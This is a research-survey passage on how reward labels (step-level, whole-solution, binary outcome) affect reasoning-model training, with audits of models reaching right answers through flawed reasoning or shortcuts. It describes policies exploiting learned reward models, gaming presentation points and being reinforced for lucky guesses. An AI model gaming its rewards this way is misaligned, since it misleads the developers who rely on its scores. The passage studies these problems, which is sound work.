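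With clean labels, one verdict per solution did nearly as well as a label on every step. This also held on questions from 14 subjects, including law and physics, where the F1 was 46.0 with one verdict and 49.5 with step labels. These results weaken the claim that the problem lies in labelling whole solutions. Lightman and colleagues found a clear advantage for step labels, but the reward model they used for comparison only predicted each solution's verdict, without tracing it to a step. A reliable verdict on the reasoning can apparently provide most of what step labels add. But a person who gives such a verdict has usually already found the first mistake, so there is little reason not to record its position.

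All these methods have difficulty with solutions in which the solver corrects a mistake. If B had later corrected its mistake and answered 7/12, the solution would contain a wrong step but still deserve a good label. Jia and colleagues suggest removing anything the solver retracted and judging only the rest, but they haven't tested this.

### Preference pairs with a shared opening

Preference training has the same problem with partly correct solutions, and a simpler remedy. Training on D over B, for example, makes even B's valid reduction of 16/64 less likely. Pairs that branch from a shared opening avoid this. Let two solutions consist of the same opening $s$ and different endings $e_w$ and $e_l$. The log-probability of each solution is the log-probability of $s$ plus that of its ending, so the opening cancels in the DPO loss:

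$$h(s,e_w)-h(s,e_l)=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(e_w\mid x,s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(e_w\mid x,s)}-\log\frac{\pi(e_l\mid x,s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(e_l\mid x,s)}\right].$$

A and B already form such a pair, with A preferred. They are identical up to 3/12 + 4/12, so the loss compares only A's 7/12 with B's 8/12 and does not penalize B's correct steps.

Step-DPO, a method from 2024, builds such pairs on purpose. It pairs the first wrong step in a solution with a correct step from the same point and ignores everything that follows. For the sum, one pair would have dividing the top and bottom of 16/64 by 16 as the preferred step and striking out the sixes as the rejected one. The method depends on finding the wrong step, and its developers used GPT-4 for that.

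In *Step-Controlled DPO*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) build preference pairs without a judge. They take a solution with the right answer, return to a randomly chosen step, and have the model write new endings from there until one gives a wrong answer. To encourage mistakes, they gradually raise the sampling temperature, which makes the model's choices more random. The original ending is the preferred one. They describe their loss as applying only to the steps after the branch, but ordinary DPO on the two full solutions gives the same loss because the terms for the shared steps cancel, so the improvement comes from the choice of pairs.

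The method assumes that solutions with correct answers have correct steps. Lu and colleagues checked 87 such solutions and found errors in 2 of 369 steps, a far lower rate than the 18.2% in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*. Even where the assumption fails, shared openings limit the harm. If D is the preferred solution, these pairs don't reinforce its digit-cancelling, because that happens in the first step, which is always part of the shared opening. But Lu and colleagues also mix in about 13,000 ordinary pairs based on final answers, which do reinforce it. The new endings can also begin with valid steps before they go wrong, and the loss makes those steps less likely along with the error.

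Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Step-DPO*, object that Step-DPO wastes the rest of the solution. They train on all the steps and weight each one by its score $r_i$ from a process reward model. In the losing solution the weight is proportional to $e^{-\gamma r_i}$, so the steps with the lowest scores are penalised most. If B's three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, then with $\gamma=1$ the faulty sum gets 53% of the total weight and each valid line gets 24%. A higher $\gamma$ would increase the faulty sum's share. But the reward model was trained on labels that mark every step according to whether the final answer was correct, so its score for a valid step depends on how often solutions containing that step succeed.

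For training a policy, that may be the right thing to measure. *GPO* (2025) considers pairs of next steps that follow the same opening, where the preferred step is the one with the higher advantage. A step's advantage $A$ is the expected reward after taking it, minus the average expected reward at that point. The paper proves that training on such pairs has the same optimum as imitating the starting model's steps, each weighted by $e^{A/\beta}$. Suppose a step leads to the right answer 3 times in 8, and the average at that point is 4 in 8. Its hard label is 1, but its advantage is −0.125, and with $\beta=0.1$ its weight is only 0.29. Training therefore discourages a step that may be valid, because the policy does better with the alternatives. A developer who wants right answers might accept that, but would also have to accept D's first line, which leads to 7/12 as reliably as A's.

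## The case for keeping the binary label

Many developers reward right answers without grading the steps. They do this partly to save money, but also because some theory suggests that partial credit can slow learning, and other results suggest that outcome labels already favour sound reasoning.

These arguments support two different labels. The case against partial credit assumes a strict label, under which only the sound solution A passes. Most developers instead use the outcome label, under which the flawed positive D also passes.

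### How half credit can trap a policy

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse which outputs gain probability during reinforcement learning. Their model has one prompt and a finite list of outputs. Each output has a score called a logit, and the policy makes the output's probability proportional to $e$ raised to that score. Training follows the exact gradient of the average reward in tiny steps, so luck in sampling plays no part. If the outputs have nothing in common, the logit $z(y)$ of output $y$ grows at the rate

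$$\frac{dz(y)}{dt}=\pi(y)\,\big[r(y)-V\big],$$

where $V$ is the policy's current average reward. The bracket is the advantage without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Because of the factor $\pi(y)$, a common output with a small advantage can grow faster than a rare one with a large advantage.

Suppose a policy has only three possible outputs, and writes a full solution 1% of the time, a partial solution 30% of the time and a failure 69% of the time. Its expected reward $V$ is 0.16 if the partial solution gets half credit, and 0.01 if the reward is binary.

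| Output | Growth with half credit | Growth with binary reward |
|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 0.01 × 0.84 = 0.0084 | 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 |
| Partial solution | 0.30 × 0.34 = 0.102 | 0.30 × (−0.01) = −0.003 |
| Failure | 0.69 × (−0.16) = −0.110 | 0.69 × (−0.01) = −0.007 |

When partial solutions get half credit, the upward push on them is about 12 times the push on full solutions, but a binary reward pushes them slightly downward.

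If the equation runs forward with half credit, partial solutions reach a probability of 90% by about time 20 and later exceed 99%. The probability of full solutions rises briefly and then falls below 0.4%. Full solutions eventually become more likely than partial ones because their reward is higher, but they take roughly 600 units of time to reach a probability of 50%, compared with about 70 under the binary reward.

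Shang and colleagues' theorem assumes a more lopsided starting policy than this one. For a partial solution worth 0.5, failures can have a starting probability of at most 5%, so nearly everything the policy writes is already partly correct. Let $q$ be the starting probability of the full solution. The time needed to get close to the maximum reward is then at least of order $q^{-14/13}$ if the partial solution gets its credit, and at most of order $q^{-1}$ if it scores the same as a failure. The guaranteed ratio between the two times grows without limit as $q$ shrinks, but very slowly. Ignoring constants, it is still below 3 when $q$ is one in a million.

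The result can also reverse when outputs are similar, because training that makes one more likely also makes the others more likely. Shang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, credit for a partial solution that closely resembles the full one no longer causes the long delay, and that withholding the credit can stop the policy from ever reaching the full solution. The near miss B is identical to A up to its last line, so rewarding B also reinforces most of A. The warning about partial credit therefore applies best to partial solutions that do not lead towards the full one.

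The same equation also shows a problem with outcome labels when some positives are flawed. Suppose the policy writes A 1% of the time and D, a flawed positive, 30% of the time, and both earn 1. Their logits grow at 0.0069 and 0.207, so D grows 30 times as fast. Half credit for D would at least let A catch up eventually, but equal rewards never favour A.

### Two constraints at once

Shang and colleagues tested the idea by training Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to follow two instructions in the same response. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise. In one pair, the response had to start with a verb, and each word had to start with the next letter of the alphabet. At the beginning of training, the model was much more likely to follow one instruction than the other. With partial credit it learned only the easier one, while with the binary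 reward it could learn both.

It did so in only about half the runs. In the others, the model learned neither instruction. The theory leaves out this risk because it uses exact gradients, whereas real training can reward a full solution only if the policy writes one. With a success rate of 1% and 16 rollouts per problem, 85% of groups contain no success, and the model learns nothing from a binary reward on those groups. With a success rate of one in 10,000, 99.8% of groups contain no success. Shang and colleagues used 96 rollouts per prompt, which makes at least one success considerably more likely.

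Both rewards tended to work well when the model started with similar chances of following each instruction. In two other pairs, one instruction was much easier at the start. With partial credit, the model still learned both instructions quickly in each pair. With the binary reward, it learned both in one pair but failed in the other. Shang and colleagues tried several pairs and reported those with representative behaviour, so the experiment shows that each outcome can happen but not how often.

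The instructions are also mostly unrelated. Following one, such as starting with a verb, brings a response no closer to following another, such as running through the alphabet, whereas a proof that lacks only its last line is nearly complete. The experiment is therefore more like grading a checklist than grading a nearly correct proof.

### Sound reasoning reaches right answers more often

A defender of outcome labels can accept that some flawed solutions earn full reward and still expect sound reasoning to win on average. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turn this into a theorem about GRPO. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that sound reasoning reaches the right answer, $\beta$ the same probability for unsound reasoning, and $p$ the share of solutions with sound reasoning. The theorem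 assumes that $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$, and that the group of rollouts is large and contains both right and wrong answers. The average advantages are then

$$\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{s}\ \text{ for sound reasoning and }\ \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{s}\ \text{ for unsound reasoning,}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The proof takes two lines. Sound solutions earn $\alpha$ on average, the whole group earns $p\alpha+(1-p)\beta$, and the difference between them is $(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)$.

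For example, suppose that 40% of solutions are sound, $\alpha$ is 0.9 and $\beta$ is 0.3. Sound solutions then get an average advantage of +0.72 and unsound ones −0.48. The unsound average is negative only because most unsound solutions reach a wrong answer. A third of the right answers still come from unsound reasoning, and each of those solutions gets +0.92, the same as a sound solution with the right answer. Sound solutions that slip at the end and reach a wrong answer get −1.08.

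An average over all unsound reasoning can therefore hide a flawed method that gives right answers. If one method succeeds at a rate $q$ and the whole group at a rate $m$, the method's average advantage is $(q-m)/s$, so training reinforces any method that succeeds more often than the policy's current average on that problem. Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 always gives the right value, so its advantage is positive whenever the policy makes any mistakes on that problem. On a hard problem that the policy solves 2% of the time, a guess that is right 10% of the time has an average advantage of +0.57. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a bias from the model's earlier training may happen to give right answers, and that outcome labels could then reinforce it.

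Even a positive average advantage doesn't guarantee that sound reasoning becomes more common, although Wen and colleagues conclude that it does. Consider again a policy whose outputs have nothing in common. Suppose 40% of its probability is spread evenly over a thousand sound solutions, all with the right answer. Another 30% goes to a single flawed text that also gets the right answer, and the rest goes to assorted failures. Here $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5, which satisfies the theorem's condition. But the logit of the flawed text grows 750 times as fast as that of any one sound solution, because the policy produces the flawed text that much more often, and sound reasoning becomes less common. In a real language model, sound solutions share patterns and so reinforce each other, which should make this outcome less likely. It could still happen with a flawed shortcut that the model writes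 in much the same way every time.

As evidence from real training, Wen and colleagues also compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained on outcome labels, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. When they counted only right answers, the base model caught up with the trained one as the number of attempts grew, and could overtake it. When they also required sound reasoning, the trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, two sets of competition problems. Its advantage was less clear on two easier sets and absent on Minerva, which has many physics problems. An 8-billion-parameter model checked the reasoning in each solution several times, and the trained model kept its high scores even when every check had to pass.

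In Wen and colleagues' training run, the share of right-answer solutions with sound reasoning rose from the first steps. After 180 steps, the model answered nearly all of the easier training questions correctly, but a substantial fraction of its responses still had flawed reasoning. On those questions $\beta$ must have been close to 1, although they expect it to fall during training. Outcome labels can't correct the remaining flaws in a group where every answer is right.

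This evidence supports the claim that training on outcome labels can improve reasoning as well as answers. It doesn't show that outcome labels work as well as other labels, because Wen and colleagues didn't train a model on a different reward. In the comparison by Mang and colleagues, rubric scores did much better than outcome labels, though a stronger model had written the rubrics.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewarded models that judge solutions only for their final verdict, and found that they became better at locating the first error. On a benchmark of agent tasks, where a model takes a series of actions, accuracy at this rose by 5.4 and 4.5 points for two models that think at length before answering, and by 2.5 points for one that doesn't. The gains on mathematics were larger. The paper's explanation is that judging a mathematical answer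 usually requires checking each step of the derivation, while an agent may fail because of an action it never took. If so, a final label teaches step-by-step checking only where a correct verdict depends on it.

### What a total reveals about the steps

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, argue that outcome labels are statistically almost as good as step labels. They consider a fixed dataset of solutions with $H$ steps each. Every step has a true reward, but the dataset records only the total. Their method looks for a step-reward function whose totals match the recorded ones as closely as possible, uses it to fill in the missing step rewards, and then trains a policy as though the dataset had contained them all along. For any policy, the error in its estimated average reward is at most of order

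$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of solutions, $|\mathcal R|$ the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ the permitted chance of failure. $C$ measures coverage. It is the largest factor by which the policy takes any step, in any given situation, more often than the dataset does. The cost of having only totals is a power of $H$, so doubling the number of steps multiplies the data needed for the same guarantee by eight. An exponential cost would have been far worse.

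The proof compares solutions that pass through the same intermediate point, so a wrong reward function can't go unnoticed by overrating one step and underrating another by the same amount. This requires grades only for whole solutions, not for individual steps. A, B and D all reach 3/12 + 4/12, and their grades are 7, 6 and 2. A and B differ only after that point, so the correct last line must be worth 1 point more than the faulty one. A and D differ only before it, so the valid reduction must be worth 5 points more than the digit-cancelling.

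With outcome labels, the same comparison shows no difference between the valid reduction and the digit-cancelling, because A and D both get 1. The theorem assumes that the recorded outcome is the sum of the true step rewards. If those rewards should reflect validity, a grade for the whole solution fits this assumption much better than a check of the final answer. The result therefore implies that whole-solution judgments can replace step labels, but it doesn't show that outcome labels can reveal flawed positives.

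Language models also lack the shared intermediate points that make the result powerful. The situation before each token is usually the entire text so far, so two solutions that reach 3/12 + 4/12 by different routes are in different situations. In their analysis of DPO, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie note that coverage of steps then reduces to coverage of whole solutions, which can be exponentially harder to achieve. The same difficulty applies to step labels, so the two kinds of label remain comparable, but neither then has a strong guarantee with a realistic amount of data.

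A second result in the paper applies when a developer can sample continuations from any point. A step's advantage, the change it makes to the expected final reward, is then a safe step reward, because maximizing it leads to the same best policy as maximizing the outcome. Suppose a solution starts with a 50% chance of success, which its steps change to 75%, then 37.5%, then 100%. The advantages are +0.25, −0.375 and +0.625, which add up to 0.5, the final reward minus the starting chance. Every solution's total differs from its outcome by the same constant, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove that using the success rates themselves as step rewards can lead to a worse policy. The soft labels in *Math-Shepherd* are success rates.

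In GRPO and similar methods, the policy gathers its own data as it learns. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) show in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* that outcome labels can be much worse than step rewards in this setting. They give an algorithm that learns efficiently from total rewards under fairly general conditions, but they also construct a two-step problem whose rewards depend on $d$ unknown numbers. The number of samples needed to learn it grows roughly as $d^2$ with step rewards, but exponentially in $d$ with totals. This problem was built for a proof and may not resemble mathematical reasoning, but it rules out any general claim that outcome labels are good enough.

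### Why developers prefer a simple check

The practical case for the binary label comes from training a policy against its grader for a long time. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, learned mostly from rules that checked its final answers and format. Its developers also tried reward models that score each reasoning step, but abandoned them for three reasons. Steps are hard to define outside narrow domains. It is also hard to tell whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Finally, the policy learns to exploit a learned reward model, and retraining that model takes more computation and complicates training. The developers still found step reward models useful for ranking finished answers, and they cautioned that their failure didn't prove the approach unworkable.

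The first two reasons apply to step labels, and a developer who grades whole solutions avoids at least the first. The third applies to any learned grader, including one that follows a rubric. *VeriGate* (2026) similarly describes outcome rewards as reliable and hard to exploit "when the verifier is trustworthy", and step reward models as potentially biased and open to exploitation. It still tries to add step rewards to GRPO, without losing the reliability of the final check.

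Other developers have found that outcome rewards give too little information. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) trained agents to analyse data. With outcome rewards alone, the reward stopped rising after 200 training steps as the policy's outputs became less varied. With step rewards included, it kept rising, and the resulting model scored higher on both test sets. Data analysis may suit step rewards unusually well, but the result shows that a model can stop improving early even when its reward is reliable.

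*Physics-R1* makes the most detailed case for a binary reward, comparing it directly with one it calls dense. The dense reward gives 1 for a right answer and adds 0.10 for putting an answer in a box, 0.15 for recognizable units and 0.20 for a well-formed fraction. It subtracts 0.25 for breaking a conservation law. Since the total can't exceed 1, the extra points make little difference among right answers and mostly reorder the wrong ones. In one example with eight rollouts, the right answer is 19.6 newtons. The advantages below are calculated from the rewards listed in *Physics-R1* and differ slightly from the advantages printed there.

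| Rollout | Dense reward | Advantage, dense | Advantage, binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four answers of 19.6 | 1 | +0.96 | +1 |
| 42.0, with units and a fraction | 0.45 | −0.45 | −1 |
| 42.0, with a fraction | 0.30 | −0.83 | −1 |
| 19.8, with units | 0.25 | −0.96 | −1 |
| No final answer | 0 | −1.59 | −1 |

The dense reward discourages a well-presented wrong answer of 42.0 less than it discourages 19.8, which is off by only about 1% because of an arithmetic slip. In the actual training data, it changed the order of 14.3% of the pairs within a group, and 87% of those changes were between two wrong answers. *Physics-R1* concludes that the policy learns to collect points for presentation. The paper's other theoretical argument, that binary rewards give the advantages the highest possible variance of 1, is weaker because dividing by the standard deviation gives any set of unequal rewards a variance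 of 1.

After 60 steps of training an 8-billion-parameter model, the binary reward led on three of four sets of open-ended physics problems.

| Accuracy (%) | Binary | Dense | Spread of binary runs over three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysReason | 32.2 | 23.3 | ±6.4 |
| OlympiadBench-Physics | 45.4 | 40.5 | ±1.5 |
| PhysOlym-A | 25.6 | 19.2 | ±1.7 |
| PhysUniBench, open-ended | 37.0 | 37.7 | ±3.6 |

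The dense version ran only once. Its deficits on the two olympiad sets are well outside the normal variation of the binary runs, but its larger deficit on PhysReason is less certain.

This is good evidence against rewarding units and fractions. It provides little evidence about partial credit for sound reasoning, because only the dense reward's penalty for violating conservation laws measured whether the physics was right. A marker who read the solutions would have ranked 19.8 above 42.0.

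*Physics-R1* also removed the problems that the policy always or never solved, about 22% of the total, before training. The policy's attempts at the remaining problems usually included both successes and failures, which a binary reward could distinguish. Credit for near misses might have helped most on the problems the policy never solved, but the filter had removed those.

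## How often the label and the reasoning disagree

How much harm outcome labels do depends on how many solutions resemble D, which reaches 7/12 through an invalid step, and how many resemble B, which makes an error after sound reasoning. Audits of solutions with correct answers have found flawed reasoning in as few as about 2% of them and in more than half. Much of this variation comes from the difficulty of the problems, and some from differences in what judges count as a flaw.

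### Right answers with a faulty step

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, made one of the most careful counts. They took solutions from twelve open Qwen and Llama models, half with right answers and half with wrong ones. Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the earliest error in each solution, which could be a miscalculation, an invalid deduction, a misused concept or the lack of a necessary justification. At least three of up to five annotators had to give the same verdict.

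| Problem set | Level | Right-answer solutions | Share with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School | 200 | 3.5% |
| MATH | Competition | 500 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad | 500 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad | 500 | 51.8% |

The true rates may be somewhat higher, because Zheng and colleagues dropped the roughly 30% of solutions that never got three matching verdicts. If two annotators both saw an error but placed it in different steps, their verdicts didn't match, so a faulty solution was more likely to be dropped than a sound one.

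The share of right answers that come from unsound reasoning rises with difficulty, even if unsound reasoning is no more likely to reach the right answer on hard problems. Suppose sound attempts reach the right answer 95% of the time and unsound ones 10%. On an easy problem, where 90% of attempts are sound, about 1% of the right answers come from unsound attempts. On a hard problem, where only 10% of attempts are sound, 49% do. By the same arithmetic, a stronger model should have a lower share on any given problem, because more of its attempts are sound. Zheng and colleagues found no model with a notably higher share than the rest, but a weak model's right answers probably come from the easier problems in each set, which would hide the difference.

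The 2 faulty steps in 369 that Lu and colleagues found belong at the easy end of this scale. The 369 steps came from 87 solutions, so at most 2.3% of the solutions were flawed. The problems came from GSM8K and MATH, and an equal mix of the two would have produced about ten flawed solutions at the rates in the table. But Lu and colleagues had already fine-tuned their model on problems from the same training sets, and the model could usually run code for its calculations. They had also removed any solution containing words such as "error" or "apologies". Length explains little of the difference between easy and hard problems. At Lu and colleagues' error rate per step, a nine-step solution, about average for OlympiadBench, would contain an error 5% of the time instead of 32%.

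To identify the kinds of faulty reasoning, Mang and colleagues collected 680 solutions from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on outcome labels. Gemini drafted a list of ways to reach a right answer by bad reasoning, and four PhD students revised the list and classified the flawed positives.

| Fault | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Dividing by x without checking that x is not 0 | 34 |
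| Numerical coincidence | Striking out the sixes in 16/64 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralization | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then asserting the rule for every n | 21 |
| Miracle Step | Jumping from confused working to the correct x = 1003 | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assuming that the triangle with the largest area is equilateral | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Finding −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

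All of these get an outcome label of 1, but a marker would score them very differently. A marker might deduct one point out of 7 for a missing check that x is not 0. In the 43 coincidences and Miracle Steps, about a third of the total, the working doesn't support the answer at all.

A count of flawed positives can therefore understate an improvement. In a separate set of 859 right answers that humans checked, 38% of those from the outcome-trained model were flawed, against 33% of those from the model trained on rubric scores. Rubric training cut Miracle Steps from 175 to 50, but harmless slips rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because longer derivations leave more room for them. In the same human labels, the share of right answers marked as flawed rises with difficulty, from 14% on MATH to 53% on OlympiadBench, much as in *ProcessBench*.

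To test where the right answer comes from after a Miracle Step, Mang and colleagues made the model answer with no reasoning and searched for its 64 most likely answers. The right answer was among them for 33 to 73% of problems, depending on the problem set. Answers on AIME, one of the four sets, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one only about 6% of the time. The model's 64 answers included the right one for 83% of problems with a Miracle Step, compared with 63% of problems with other kinds of flawed positive.

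Mang and colleagues suspect that the model memorized some answers before it received any reward, but they call the evidence correlational. If the 83% was calculated from the 21 Miracle Steps in the table, its standard error is about 8 points. The corresponding figure for sound solutions would also help, because the answer to any problem the model gets right may be easy for it to guess.

Larger models also produce flawed positives. Mang and colleagues asked four leading models of 2025 the same 32 hard questions, once each, and had humans check the reasoning behind the correct answers. The reasoning was flawed in 4 of 29 correct answers from GPT-5, 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 from Claude 4 Sonnet and 12 of 25 from o4-mini.

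These figures do not estimate how often the four models are right for bad reasons in general, because a question entered the set only if the small Qwen model had answered it correctly at least once in 32 attempts and every one of those correct solutions was flawed. This favours questions that are hard to solve soundly but easy to answer correctly with flawed reasoning. In the arithmetic above, it lowers the share of sound attempts and raises the success rate of the others, both of which increase the flawed share. The counts are also small, and four in 29 is compatible with a true rate of about 5 to 31%. Some of o4-mini's apparent flaws may only be omitted steps, since its answers were very terse. Several of the faults were gaps in rigour, such as GPT-5 ignoring the case of a zero denominator in one solution.

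### Shortcuts in newer models

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) audited 3,528 solutions by eleven models to problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The problems came from competitions and from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts. The table covers seven of the models.

| Model | Right answers (%) | Share of those reached by a shortcut (%) |
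|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0 | 8.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9 | 11.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1 | 21.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0 | 21.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0 | 23.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5 | 28.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1 | 44.1 |

The share of all solutions, right or wrong, that took a shortcut also rose with difficulty, from 2.2% on textbook problems to 28.3% on competition problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam.

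Newer model versions usually take fewer shortcuts. On a shared set of problems, the shortcut rate fell from 49.5% for GPT-5.1 to 37.0% for GPT-5.4. For Claude Opus, it fell from 50.3% in version 4.5 to 20.4% in version 4.7, then rose to 35.2% in version 4.8. A stronger model's shortcuts are also more likely to reach the right answer. GPT-4.1's did so only 7% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.7's did so about 43% of the time, marginally more often than its other solutions. Outcome labels therefore reward a larger share of a stronger model's shortcuts.

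It seems the models mostly couldn't have derived these answers properly even if they had tried. When a strict prompt told three of the models to avoid shortcuts and let them decline to answer, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share of answers that were right without a shortcut also fell, from 34.7% to 31.3%, instead of rising to compensate. The models declined 22.5% of the questions.

Ren and colleagues identified shortcuts by a majority vote of three language models. They tested this panel on 300 solutions, each labelled by one expert with a PhD. It agreed with the experts 75% of the time, missing 39% of the shortcuts they had found and flagging 17% of the solutions they had cleared. Ren and colleagues call their shortcut rates lower bounds because the panel's misses outnumbered its false alarms. This argument is weak on its own because they deliberately oversampled suspicious solutions.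 But experts also found shortcuts in 21% of the solutions that an earlier single-model auditor had passed. Allowing for this raises that auditor's estimated shortcut rate in mathematics from 31% to about 37% for the three strongest models at the time, and in chemistry from 21% to about 38%.

A shortcut can still be valid, though. Ren and colleagues count a solution as a shortcut if it replaces the step that the problem tests with search, recall or guesswork. In one of their examples, the problem gives a 32-digit number and asks for six consecutive primes that multiply to it. The model took the sixth root, tested the odd numbers nearby and multiplied candidates until one product matched. This avoids the intended number theory but still proves the answer, because a whole number has only one prime factorization. A marker who cared only about validity could give it 7 out of 7.

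The two standards often disagree. Ren and colleagues ran an ordinary step checker on 226 solutions with correct answers. It found no errors in 15% of the solutions that used a shortcut, and local errors in 53% of those that didn't. Their rates therefore aren't directly comparable with those in *ProcessBench*.

Even audits that look only for invalid steps can use different thresholds. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) scores each step from 0 to 1 and calls a trace flawed if the average is below 0.8. D, with one invalid step in three, averages 0.67 and fails. A ten-step solution with one invalid step averages 0.9 and passes, although *ProcessBench* would count it as flawed.

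How often a model reaches a right answer through a shortcut depends at least as much on the task as on the model. In Ren and colleagues' audit, GPT-5.5 used shortcuts for a fifth of its right answers. Yet a manual check of all 413 successful runs by GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in *AGORA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about workplace documents, found no shortcuts. In those runs, the models parsed tables and recomputed figures in code, and a guess seems unlikely to produce the same numbers.

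### Wrong answers with mostly sound reasoning

Researchers have measured near misses much less than flawed positives. If every step must be valid, there are few near misses to measure. Zheng and colleagues' annotators judged fewer than 1% of solutions with wrong final answers to be free of errors. Near misses matter only if the standard gives credit for nearly correct work, and anyone counting them has to specify how close to correct the work must be.

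The position of the first error gives some indication of how much correct reasoning a failed solution contains. In *ProcessBench*, a large share of the first errors in faulty solutions fell in the first four steps on GSM8K and MATH, where these solutions average 5.3 and 6.8 steps. On the two olympiad sets, the first errors fell mostly between the second and sixth steps, out of about nine. Many failed solutions therefore go wrong well before the end, unlike B. But these figures include flawed positives, which make up 3% of the faulty solutions on GSM8K and 34% on Omni-MATH.

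A solution can also be nearly correct despite an early error. If it miscopies a number in its first line but uses the right method throughout, it might earn most of the marks. A proof that opens with sound but routine steps might earn very few marks if it fails at the one hard step.

One early error often decides the outcome label. In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) planted a single error in the first step of a solution and let a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model continue. Differently trained versions of the model reached the right answer on 19 to 24% of 100 such problems, while the best version solved 41% of problems without a planted error. Some of the failed solutions presumably contain competent work that builds on the planted error.

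*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* found that about half the steps in wrong-answer solutions were right, but that average doesn't show how many solutions were nearly right. Average marks for proofs have the same limitation. QED-Nano's 44.9% on ProofBench could mean that every proof earned about 3 points out of 7, or that 45% earned full marks and the rest earned nothing. Graded feedback would help much more in the first case. The number of proofs at each mark would show how the scores were distributed, and a developer who already grades proofs could publish those counts without any further grading.

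A binary label can also count some near misses as correct by design. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) instructs its judge model to accept any proof that would earn at least 5 points out of 7. B, with 6 points, would pass, so a near miss under this label is a proof worth 3 or 4.

Jha and Kumar (2026), in *CADENCE*, offer a cheaper measure, which is how close a wrong answer comes to the right number. If $g$ is the right answer and $a$ the model's, the credit is

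$$p=\frac{1}{1+|a-g|/\max(|g|,1)}.$$

About 12% of wrong answers from a small Qwen model scored above 0.1 early in training. That threshold is very lenient, since an answer of 199 would pass when the correct answer is 20. The score also has little to do with reasoning. It would give B's 8/12 a 0.92 and C's hopeless 17/67 a 0.75.

Right answers that a checker rejects for their format, such as 112/192 for 7/12, don't belong in any of these counts. Checkers can also accept wrong answers. Ren and colleagues accept numerical answers within 5% of the reference, so a solution that gets 19.8 newtons instead of 19.6 through an arithmetic slip counts as right. They also found that about 3% of the problems they sampled were defective, with a wrong reference answer or impossible conditions.

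### Judges that guess the verdict

Models that assign labels can also be right for bad reasons. Many reward models now write a critique of two responses and then pick the better one, and developers often train them with a reward of 1 for the right choice and 0 for the wrong one. With only two choices, a guess earns the reward half the time. Suppose a model can tell which response is better 60% of the time and guesses otherwise. It will be right 80% of the time, and a quarter of its correct choices will be lucky guesses.

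*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* reports similar rates. On comparisons of chatbot answers from HelpSteer3, the critique was flawed in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of a 7-billion-parameter reward model's. The label and the reasoning agreed much more often on MATH-500, which the paper attributes to the far larger number of possible answers. Mang and colleagues found a rate of 14% on problems from the same source, which suggests that having many possible answers helps less with small models, or that their annotators were stricter.

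A critique counts as "flawed" here if a language model judged that it didn't make the same main points as a human-written critique. In a test on 49 hand-labelled critiques, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 92% of the time when it could see the human critique and 73% of the time when it couldn't. GPT-5-mini did no better than chance without the human critique. However, comparing critiques this way counts accurate nitpicking as flawed, and it may penalize a good reason that the human didn't mention.

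Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured how many of a human's reasons for preferring a response a model judge recovers. The best of 19 models recovered about 40%. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini picked the better response about equally often, but o3-mini recovered almost 50% fewer of the reasons. In one comparison, the user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters. Both models chose the right response, but o3 checked the lengths, while o3-mini praised the emojis and the heading "Under 100 Characters".

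Wang and colleagues allowed each judge a fixed number of reasons, typically five, while the human lists had up to seven, so even a perfect judge could score below 100%. A score of 40% therefore doesn't mean that 60% of the judge's reasons were wrong. Without a limit, a judge could raise its score by listing more reasons. *EnGRICH* (2026) discourages this by using an F1 score, which falls as the judge lists more unmatched reasons.

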